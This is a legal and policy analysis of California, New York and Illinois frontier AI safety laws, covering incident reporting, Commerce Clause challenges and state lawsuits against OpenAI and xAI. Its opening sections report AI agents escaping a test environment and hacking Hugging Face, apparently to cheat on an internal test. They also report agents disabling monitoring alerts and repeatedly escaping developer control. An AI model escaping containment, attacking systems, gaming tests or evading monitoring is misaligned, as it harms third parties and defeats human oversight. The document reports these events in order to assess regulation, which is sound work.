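The clearest evidence that the danger is real came in July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing unreleased models as agents, meaning they were set up to carry out tasks by themselves. The agents left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had directed them to attack Hugging Face.

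According to San Jose Inside's *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), 700 agents took part in the hacking. Other reports mention two models, which is compatible with that figure because one model can run as many agents at once. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026).

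Hugging Face's security team logged more than 17,000 attack events, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The company found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, but it was still checking whether the agents had reached partner or customer data. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

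The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. But they did not cause damage near the scale the definition requires. These accounts include no deaths, injuries or losses near $1 billion, and no other publicly reported incident appears to have reached the threshold.

California is now in a position somewhat like Maine's after the parasites it feared turned up in a shipment of baitfish. California can point to an actual break-in by AI agents, so a challenger can no longer call that part of the danger imaginary. It is still uncertain whether such an attack will ever kill dozens of people or do $1 billion of damage.

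The break-in is much weaker evidence of risk from biological and chemical weapons, because a disaster of that kind would probably also require a person who wanted to cause one and could get the materials. A state would need separate evidence of that risk.

### What developers have found about their own models

After the break-in, OpenAI also warned that without sufficient safeguards its models "can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems". Less than a month later, it announced that Astra, a model still in development, had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place.

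In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). About a month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

The break-in is hard to dismiss as a company exaggerating its models' abilities to impress customers and investors, because Hugging Face also investigated it and it led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. A court might reasonably have that concern about some other announcements.

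The problem seems to extend beyond OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri later said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. He was arguing that California had unfairly singled out his company, but a state defending a law that covers all large developers could cite this as evidence that they all need oversight.

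### A warning the law did not require

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Constantin, citing Politico, wrote that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to announce it.

The gap comes from the way the law defines a critical safety incident. The definition covers these events:

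- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

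Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. A break-in that exposes data but injures nobody usually falls outside the whole list. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition, so their shorter deadlines probably would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in either.

OpenAI's discovery about disabled monitoring comes closer to the last item, but it would qualify only if it involved deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can't check whether the company reported it to California, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

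On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

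OpenAI's request helps a state argue that the danger is real and that a state can usefully act on it, since a company that the law regulates now accepts both points. But OpenAI asked for changes because the existing law had missed an incident of this kind, which makes it harder for California to claim that SB 53 already provides early warning.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to support the new rules. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect established developers by raising costs for newer ones. He added that the precautions might still be needed. OpenAI's support is therefore weaker evidence for the rules than its reports of its own models' behavior.

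### California sues on other grounds

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta called the Hugging Face incident "entirely foreseeable".

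The suit relies on two older and more general areas of law rather than on SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that public nuisance law covers conduct that puts infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. SB 53's penalty section would have let him seek at most $1 million per violation.

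Bonta also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). If he can prove this, a state could argue that the July break-in was one of many failures and that others may follow. But no court has tested the allegation, and the number doesn't measure how serious the other incidents were. An agent that briefly ignores an instruction is a much smaller problem than one that attacks another company.

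In a future constitutional case, a company challenging SB 53 could cite the suit to argue that California already has general laws against dangerous testing, so the new one adds little. California could reply that a lawsuit comes after an incident, whereas SB 53 is meant to reveal danger earlier.

Bonta's complaint makes that reply somewhat harder to defend, because he argues that nobody knows the full extent of the risk due to OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". SB 53 was supposed to provide transparency, and it had been in force for more than ten months. The law might need stronger enforcement or a wider definition of incidents, or it might not work well.

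### Do frameworks and reports reduce the risk?

The July break-in is evidence about the hazard, but it does not show that publishing frameworks and filing reports makes a catastrophe less likely, so the benefit of these laws also remains unproven. The International AI Safety Report, a review by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls governments' position an "evidence dilemma". If they wait for clear evidence of danger, they may act too late, but if they act early, they may adopt measures that do not work.

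OpenAI's pause on Astra is some of the better evidence that written thresholds can matter. The company found that a model had crossed one and held back some work until it had improved security. But the California legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused without SB 53. For these companies, the law mainly adds a penalty for not following their frameworks, along with a duty to publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days.

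*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a sensible reason to choose disclosure over technical standards that might soon be out of date, but it is not evidence that disclosure has made any model safer.

Critics doubt that California can tell whether companies are keeping their promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits should partly address this problem, but the first ones are not due until 2028. The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's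 yearly revenue, so the fine alone may not deter a company that expects to gain much more by releasing a model early.

There is little data on whether the paperwork these laws require improves safety, and plausible arguments exist on both sides. It might do nothing, because the laws leave room for a developer to write a vague framework, follow it perfectly and build the same model as before. But a company that has to write down what it will do about a dangerous model may prepare for one sooner, and employees in California and Illinois can report broken promises with legal protection.

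Some of that data will be hard to get. There are few AI developers, and they offer the same models across the country, so nobody can easily compare them the way Consolidated compared its trucks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's analysis, concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard. That leaves few large American developers outside the laws for comparison.

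Counting catastrophes would not work either. For illustration, suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and a law reduces this to 0.9 percent. To detect the difference by counting catastrophes alone, researchers would need roughly 70,000 years of data with the law and another 70,000 without it.

Smaller incidents happen often enough to provide better evidence of whether the law works. If a developer lost control of its agents 80 times in one year and 50 times in the next, with the same amount of testing and the incidents independent of one another, chance would be unlikely to explain the drop. The law might not explain it either, since OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the July break-in without a change in the law. SB 53 also does not require developers to report most of these incidents, because nobody gets hurt. California therefore does not collect some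 of the figures that could best test its law. New York may be able to collect them, because the amended RAISE Act lets the office that administers it consider additional reporting requirements.

### Developers the laws leave out

These laws also have limited reach. They do not cover models trained with less computing power, even dangerous ones, and California's legislature acknowledged that such models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. A state also has little power over a foreign developer with no business there. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois), so few large developers will want to avoid all of them. But someone could use a model from elsewhere to attack people in California.

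OpenAI's unreported break-in is a different problem. California could have required OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, to report the incident, but the legislature had defined reportable incidents too narrowly. It could fix that by amending the law.

Starting on 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's emergency services office to publish a yearly anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summary will leave out incidents that companies did not have to report and did not disclose, so a short list would not be evidence that little had gone wrong. The state's technology department must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers.

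## How heavy a burden do these laws put on interstate commerce?

The three frontier AI laws mostly require paperwork, most of which a large developer can probably do once for the whole country. States have sought much more in other disputes about AI. xAI, the maker of Grok, claimed that a Colorado law might force it to retrain its model, and Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without outside safeguards. Courts now usually require proof of a substantial burden before they consider a law's benefit, so a challenger's chances depend heavily on which kind of duty it contests.

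### One model for fifty states

Developers usually train a model once and offer it everywhere. Critics of state AI laws argue that a rule about how to build or test a model therefore governs the whole country, even if only one state passed it. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, made this argument for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. They wanted Congress to regulate the national market for AI models, and states to regulate only harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud.

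One of their main examples was New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it, before the 2026 amendment. That version covered any model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A developer in another state with no New York customers could therefore become liable if another company used its model for a service there. They argued that it wouldn't help much for the developer to forbid use in New York, because people could easily get around the ban. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download has even less control over where it is used.

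Much of their case is about small companies. A start-up often has no general counsel or policy staff, so testing and disclosure rules burden it more than a large firm. That worry is reasonable for AI laws in general, but the frontier AI laws put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company has duties under them only if it can afford an enormous training run.

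Perault and Ramaswamy also argued that assessing catastrophic risks could distract developers from fixing more routine safety problems. If so, the laws would do less for safety, much as Arizona's train limit may have traded one kind of accident for another. But that would be a reason to doubt the laws' benefit, not evidence that they obstruct trade.

The law firm memo Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more cautious. It concluded that after *Ross* a company needs to show more than the cost of complying, and it identified the laws most open to attack under the Pike test:

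- laws that a company can't avoid by leaving the state's market
- laws that it can't satisfy by making a separate version for that state
- laws whose cost it can't pass on to its customers
- laws that burden some consumers in other states much more than the state's own.

The firm was advising a client, the American Innovators Network, on the limits on state AI laws. It thought a Pike claim was "relatively unlikely to succeed" where a company can keep its product out of one state, for example by geofencing (blocking users by location).

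The federal government has taken the challengers' side. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in January 2026 the department announced an AI Litigation Task Force to do so. According to the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, the order warned that state rules threatened American "AI dominance" and encouraged agencies to explore withholding federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed to begin its suit against Colorado, quotes the order's objection to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

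The order can't override a state law by itself. As the Harvard essay points out, preemption must be based on something Congress has enacted, and Congress has passed no general AI law. The Task Force therefore has to persuade judges that particular state laws are invalid, just as a private company would have to.

The fear of a patchwork of state laws resembles Chief Justice Stone's worry about train lengths in 1945, which also rested mostly on bills that never became law. Perault and Ramaswamy counted more than 1,000 proposed state AI laws in 2025, but many AI laws don't cover frontier models. By December 2026 three states had frontier AI laws, which largely copied one another. A judge could reasonably give some weight to rules that other states are likely to adopt, but a count of bills on every AI topic is a poor guide to what those rules will be.

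### What might compliance cost?

The challengers' most concrete cost figures come from other laws. Perault and Ramaswamy cited a study of Europe's privacy law which found that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent after it took effect, while large companies' profits fell by less than 5 percent. This supports their point that complicated rules can favour big firms. But it is weak evidence about laws that exempt most small firms, and changing how a company handles customer data may cost far more than publishing a safety plan.

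They also cited a legislative estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would impose costs "possibly in the hundreds of millions of dollars annually" on California's own local government agencies. Most of that cost would therefore fall inside the state, where voters could object, and the dormant Commerce Clause is mainly concerned with costs that fall outside it.

States don't always produce better numbers. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its new AI rules would cost companies, and asked the state to produce one before finalizing them. An estimate would be useful for making policy, but in a Pike case the challenger has to prove the burden, so missing figures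 usually help the state.

Without good data, it is still possible to see what the argument about fifty regimes depends on:

total cost = cost of complying in the first state + (number of states − 1) × extra cost of each further state

Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year complying with the first state's rules. If every other state requires a separate effort of the same size, complying in all fifty states costs $500 million a year, about as much as the smallest large developer earns. If the developer can reuse nearly all of its work, so that each further state adds only $200,000, the total is about $20 million. These figures are invented, but they show that the total cost depends much more on how closely the states' laws match than on how many states have them.

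The existing laws are closer to the second case, because a developer can write one framework that covers every item on all three lists. Illinois's audit is an exception and could cost much more than sending the same document to another office.

Even a large total cost might not be enough to win a challenge to a state law. The pork producers in *Ross* alleged costs of at least $290 million and still lost. An AI developer would have a stronger argument if it showed that a law forces changes on people who have nothing to do with the state.

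### Can a developer treat one state differently?

Courts in early internet cases assumed that a website could not tell which state a visitor was in. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down a New York law against sending sexual material harmful to minors over the internet. According to the Harvard essay, the decision rested on the factual premise that publishers had no good way to tell who was in New York. To obey the law, they would have had to change what they showed to everyone.

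The judge in *Pataki* also applied the Pike test and discounted the law's benefit because its reach was limited. New York could do nothing about material from outside the United States, and it would have trouble prosecuting people in other states whose only link to New York was the internet. Protecting children was clearly a legitimate aim, but the judge thought this law would do little to protect them while burdening internet traffic across the whole country.

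The essay argues that technology has undermined the premise. It relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring certain pornography sites to check their users' ages. The Court noted how much the internet had changed since its earlier rulings. The essay adds that companies can now locate users, verify their identities and switch features on or off by location. AI companies already adapt their services to different countries' privacy laws. On this view, differences between state laws matter under the Commerce Clause only if a company can't comply with each state's law separately.

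*Paxton* was a free speech case, so it doesn't decide these questions under the Commerce Clause. The inference is still good for rules about what a chatbot may show its users, because a developer can add a warning or refuse certain requests in one state while the same model keeps running elsewhere.

Location tools help less with rules about training, because they work on a finished model. A developer that had to train its model differently for one state would need to build a second version or change the model for everyone. In *Ross*, Chief Justice Roberts had a similar concern about hogs, because a farmer can't raise one part of a pig to California's standard and the rest to Indiana's. Perault and Ramaswamy's point about downloadable models also still holds after *Paxton*, since a developer can't switch off copies that other people run on their own computers.

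Arnold & Porter thought such open models might still be hard to protect, because a court might treat giving a model away as just one way of doing business, and the Commerce Clause does not guarantee any particular way of doing business. The firm suggested a developer would have a better chance if it showed that it could not pass on the cost by charging for the model or selling advertising.

Geofencing is also of little use against a danger that arises before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's tests, and blocking customers in New York would not have protected New Yorkers from them. A state that wants to reduce that risk has a reason to regulate development itself, even though such a rule is harder to confine to one state. Regulating only uses within the state is therefore a less complete solution for frontier AI than for fraud or fake images.

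### The duties compared

| Duty | Where a state has imposed or sought it | Can a developer confine it to one state? | Likely burden on interstate commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Rarely needs to, since one framework can serve every state | Small while the laws match |
| Report serious incidents | California, New York, Illinois | Yes, by sending a separate report to each state | Very small |
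| Undergo a yearly audit | Illinois | Rarely needs to, unless states demand different audits | Small to moderate |
| Change how a model is trained | Colorado's 2024 law, on xAI's reading | Only by making a second version or adjusting the finished model | Possibly large |
| Halt development | Florida's request to a court | No | Very large |

These ratings are rough judgments, because no court has measured the burden of any of these duties. A developer might also object that a duty regulates conduct outside the state. After *Ross*, that argument is strongest against a law that directly regulates what people do in another state.

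Arnold & Porter thought states had fairly strong legal grounds to regulate AI that a company develops, deploys or sells within their borders. But the firm thought a hypothetical North Dakota law that regulated the development of AI applications to make AI safe, including in other states, could be vulnerable to legal challenge, especially if the development had little effect in North Dakota.

The duty to publish a framework is easy to defend because the public in the state can read the framework. The duty to follow it goes further, because New York could seek a penalty for conduct outside the state, such as a company ignoring its own security plan at a data centre in Texas.

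Regulating out-of-state companies is less of a problem for California. According to xAI, four of the main companies selling AI to businesses (xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) are headquartered there. When California regulates them, it mostly regulates conduct within the state, and the companies can lobby the legislature that made the rules. New York and Illinois are regulating companies that probably make their important decisions in California.

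They can still reasonably answer that these companies sell to people in New York and Illinois, that a catastrophe could kill people there, and that each company chose the promises in its own framework. Enforcing those promises is a little like enforcing a warranty on goods made in another state. The securities law that Justice Gorsuch distinguished in *Ross* was different because it governed transactions between people with no connection to Illinois.

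A developer whose model reaches a state only through another company has a better argument. It could cite *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), in which the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that controlled the prices drug makers charged wholesalers outside the state for drugs that later reached Minnesotans. But that ruling was about prices, and the law firm Arnold & Porter said it was uncertain whether the ruling would apply to other kinds of rules.

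Incident reporting rules raise few such problems, because a company can tell a state about an event without changing how it runs its models. A company that reports within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. In the mudguard case, by contrast, Illinois required a guard that Arkansas did not allow, so trucking companies could not satisfy both states by following the stricter rule.

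An audit requires more work from people outside the state, since the auditor needs access to the developer's unredacted documents and perhaps its staff. The extra burden is small if other states accept the Illinois audit or require the same one. But if ten states each demand a different audit, the fifty-regimes argument becomes much stronger. A state that required a local auditor would have a harder time defending its law, because courts have long distrusted laws that force companies to do work inside the state.

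None of the three frontier AI laws requires a particular training method, though a developer may choose to train differently because of something in its own framework. If a state did require one, the developer could argue that it had to change its product nationwide, which fits the second kind of law on Arnold & Porter's list. It would need evidence for this, because developers can often adjust a finished model or filter its answers, and a court should not assume that every change needs a new training run.

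### Florida's request to halt development

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleged that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, failed to warn Floridians of its dangers and created a public nuisance. On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued.

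*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request would stop OpenAI from building new models "without independent guardrails" and keep minors off ChatGPT. The limit on new models would burden other states far more. OpenAI could try to block minors only in Florida, but it can't stop developing a model only for Florida, so an order of that kind would delay the model for customers in all fifty states.

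This is the heaviest burden of any measure considered here. OpenAI could not avoid it by making a separate version, and leaving Florida might not help if the order covered development anywhere. People in other states would lose a product their own governments allow. The order also looks more like Arizona's train limit than California's pork law does, because one state would interrupt a service that people and businesses elsewhere depend on.

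The extraterritorial objection is strong for the same reason. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so a Florida judge would be controlling research in California. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), which xAI cites in its own case, the U.S. Supreme Court limited a Utah court's power to punish an insurer for its conduct in other states. That decision rested on the Due Process Clause rather than the Commerce Clause, but like Florida's request, it concerned a court's sanction against one company.

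Florida has some good answers. It says OpenAI misled people in Florida, and a state has a strong interest in stopping fraud against its residents. Its motion cites the Hugging Face break-in and other cases where OpenAI's models got past restraints. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported that the motion also relied on an Axios story about tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, though most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused real harm. Florida could argue that banning only in-state sales of a new model would not protect Floridians if the model escaped during testing.

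The practical burden might also be smaller than it sounds. OpenAI could keep working if it accepted outside safeguards, and it had recently announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. An order that only repeated the company's own plan would add little burden at first. The burden would grow if OpenAI wanted to resume and Florida's court did not think the new safeguards were good enough.

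OpenAI replied that it was committed to working with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". A general rule would be fairer to OpenAI, but if it halted every developer, it would burden interstate commerce more than an injunction against one company, whose competitors can keep serving customers.

A federal judge had already sent the lawsuit back to Florida's courts, finding no federal jurisdiction over the claims and holding that "complete preemption" did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Complete preemption is a narrow rule under which federal law takes over a whole type of claim, so the ruling did not settle whether the injunction would violate the Commerce Clause. OpenAI could raise that objection in state court, because state judges must also apply the Constitution.

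### xAI's case against Colorado

The best-developed Commerce Clause claim against a state AI law challenges a law on algorithmic discrimination, not one on catastrophic risk. Colorado passed SB 24-205 in 2024 to regulate AI used in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. The law required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" and to disclose how they dealt with it, with penalties of $20,000 per violation. xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect.

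xAI's extraterritorial argument began with the law's definition of a consumer, which covered any Colorado resident and did not require that person to be in Colorado. Suppose a Coloradan visits a clinic in another state, and the clinic uses Grok to help make a medical decision. xAI argued that it could be liable even if the clinic had no business in Colorado. Geofencing would not solve this, because the user is outside the state.

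That is a good objection to the law's wording. In 2022 the Eighth Circuit struck down a similar feature of a Minnesota law, which regulated bullion dealers' sales to Minnesota residents anywhere in the world. But xAI acknowledged that it had many users in Colorado and did business with companies there. A court could uphold the law for sales in Colorado without deciding whether it can apply to the travelling patient.

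Under the Pike test, xAI alleged that it would have to alter its products nationwide and that any retraining of Grok would take "significant economic and engineering investment", but it gave no dollar figure in its Pike claim. It also compared AI to railways and highways, quoting a 1999 appeals decision that said the internet needed a "cohesive national scheme of regulation". The comparison matters because *Ross* treated laws that obstruct transport separately. The comparison would fit a halt to development better than a disclosure rule, since a company can publish a document and keep serving everyone.

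xAI called the law's benefit "highly speculative" because Colorado's legislature had made no findings that AI was causing discrimination. It also argued that existing laws already forbade discrimination in the same areas. California's frontier law is less exposed to the first point, since its legislature did record its concerns. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, supported the suit and likewise accused Colorado of extraterritorial regulation.

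The federal government joined xAI's suit on 24 April, but on a different ground. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reported that the Justice Department relied on the Equal Protection Clause, arguing that the law would push companies to discriminate by race and sex to even out results. This was the administration's first move in court against state AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

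The department may have had reasons other than doubts about the Commerce Clause claim for focusing on equal protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an automatic right to join equal protection cases that its attorney general certifies as important, and the judge let the department join under that provision. The administration also had a political reason to focus on discrimination. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that officials presented the move as part of a campaign against "woke ideology". Because of this focus, the government's first intervention did little to test the Commerce Clause theory in the executive order.

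Three days later a magistrate judge paused the case at both sides' request. He barred Weiser from enforcing the law, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules.

Colorado then repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reported. The old law never took effect. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal still singled it out in July. The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls it narrower. It requires companies that use AI to influence important decisions to notify people,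 explain bad outcomes and let them correct wrong data. Those duties don't obviously require a developer to retrain anything, so xAI may find it harder to argue that the new law changes its product nationwide.

The court had not ruled on the Commerce Clause claims by 16 November 2026, according to the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* page. Colorado's rules were still in draft in late October, when the state held a hearing on them. xAI could amend its complaint once the rules are final, or drop some of its claims.

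No Commerce Clause lawsuit against California's, New York's or Illinois's frontier AI law appears to have been reported. Developers may see little point in fighting duties they can meet cheaply, and OpenAI has asked California for stronger ones. Developers may also prefer to sue on other constitutional grounds. When xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, it relied only on the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge refused an injunction in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed.

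A free speech challenge might also suit the frontier AI laws better than a commerce clause challenge. Perault and Ramaswamy cite Ninth Circuit rulings that social media disclosure laws violated the First Amendment. A developer could object to being made to publish its views on risk, and it would not have to prove any burden on interstate commerce.

### Congress could settle the question

In the summer of 2025, Congress debated a moratorium on state AI laws but did not enact one. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* treats the framework and the executive order as parts of the same effort against state regulation.

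A Republican and a Democrat in the House released a more specific draft in June 2026. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In October the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither proposal appears to have become law.

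The House draft would probably displace much of the three frontier AI laws, whether or not they burden commerce. Its effect on Florida's lawsuit is less clear, because the suit relies on general laws about deception and nuisance. Those laws don't target AI development, even though the order Florida seeks would stop some of it. Unless Congress addressed such lawsuits explicitly, it could remove the cheaper state duties and leave companies arguing in court about the most expensive one.

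## Would an uncertain reduction in catastrophic AI risk count as a local benefit?

If a developer proved that a frontier AI law substantially burdens interstate commerce, a court would have to decide what local benefits the law provides. A lower chance of catastrophe probably counts as one, because courts have let states guard against uncertain dangers before and the Pike test requires only putative benefits. How much weight that benefit would carry is far less settled, and depends on which doubt the developer raises about it and whether the court counts benefits to people in other states.

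### A harm with no precedent

The baitfish and tanker cases are the best precedents for a state that wants to regulate an uncertain hazard. In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court let Maine keep out parasites that might have proved harmless, but scientists at least knew which parasites to look for.

Washington State had more evidence when it regulated oil tankers, because lawmakers knew what would happen if one ran aground in Puget Sound, even though they didn't know whether one would. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *US v Locke*, a later tanker case, Congress and Washington both tightened their rules after the supertanker Torrey Canyon spilled its oil off England in 1967. Washington's lawyer told the Court that the legislature feared a similar disaster in Puget Sound and had banned the largest tankers to limit "the most disastrous possible oil spill".

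No AI disaster comparable to the Torrey Canyon oil spill has happened. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, so some of the steps toward a catastrophe have occurred, but nobody died. A state would be asking a court to infer that a similar failure could kill more than 50 people. That is a larger inference than Washington asked for, and closer to the one Maine asked for.

The years that have passed without a catastrophe are only weak evidence for a developer who argues that the risk is low. Suppose companies had been running frontier models for four years, with the same chance of catastrophe each year. Four years without a catastrophe would be 96 percent likely if that chance were 1 percent, and still about 66 percent likely if it were 10 percent. Such a record is strong evidence only against very high risks, above roughly 50 percent a year, and it is even weaker evidence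 about the more capable models that companies will build next. The state can't use so short a record to show that the risk is high, either.

Catastrophic AI risk is also less specific to one state than the risks in both precedents, which helps challengers. Maine's witnesses described its lakes as unusually delicate, and one testified that no other state had real fishing for landlocked salmon. In the tanker case, U.S. Supreme Court Justice Marshall would have upheld the size limit partly because Puget Sound was unusually vulnerable to large spills and difficult to navigate. A state may well understand its own waters better than Congress does, but it has no such advantage with an engineered virus, which would threaten Ohio about as much as New York. This is a good argument for a national law, but it doesn't mean that New Yorkers gain nothing from a state one.

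### Does a disclosure law resemble Iowa's truck limit?

Even if a catastrophe is possible, a developer could argue that publishing safety plans does nothing to prevent one. Iowa lost its truck case because it had not proved that its law improved safety. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that it was "not clear that there is any correlation" between the procedures in state AI bills and better safety. They added that a malicious developer could follow every procedure and still release something harmful.

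But the trucking companies in Iowa had compared both kinds of truck on the same routes, and no developer has a comparable study showing that safety frameworks and incident reports don't work. Under the Pike test the challenger has to prove its case, so if the correlation is merely unclear, the state should win on this point. The malicious developer is not a very good example either, because safety rules can still prevent accidents even if they don't stop someone who intends harm.

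Before New York amended its RAISE Act, Perault and Ramaswamy said the bill did not contain a single provision that strengthened protection against unsafe AI. Yet by their own account, the bill required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and they worried that it could block a model's release. A law that can keep a dangerous model off the market provides some protection. Their criticism fits the milder, amended law better than the version they were criticising.

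*What is California's AI safety law*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings, points out that much of SB 53 "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow". A company can't easily argue that the law is a heavy burden if it already does most of what the law requires. But in that case, the only benefit the state can claim is that the law makes companies follow those practices or openly change them.

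### What is information worth?

A state would not have to prove that disclosure prevents catastrophes if courts counted the information itself as a benefit. The main obstacle to this argument is *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on company takeovers.

The Illinois law covered tender offers, which are public offers to buy a company's shares directly from its shareholders. A bidder had to notify the state and the target company 20 business days before an offer took effect. Illinois's secretary of state could then call a hearing and block the offer if he found it unfair. MITE, a company based in Connecticut, ignored the law and offered $28 a share for Chicago Rivet & Machine, about $4 more than the market price.

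Illinois said its law gave shareholders better information and more time to decide. Justice White replied that the federal Williams Act already gave them most of the same protections. He doubted that the extra disclosures would help shareholders much, and he thought the delays might cause offers that would benefit them to fail. He concluded that the protections were "for the most part, speculative".

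White objected mainly that Illinois had added little to an existing federal law. No federal law yet requires developers to publish frontier safety frameworks, so the state AI laws add more. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. If Congress enacted similar duties but left the state laws in place, a challenger could cite *MITE* to argue that the state versions had become redundant.

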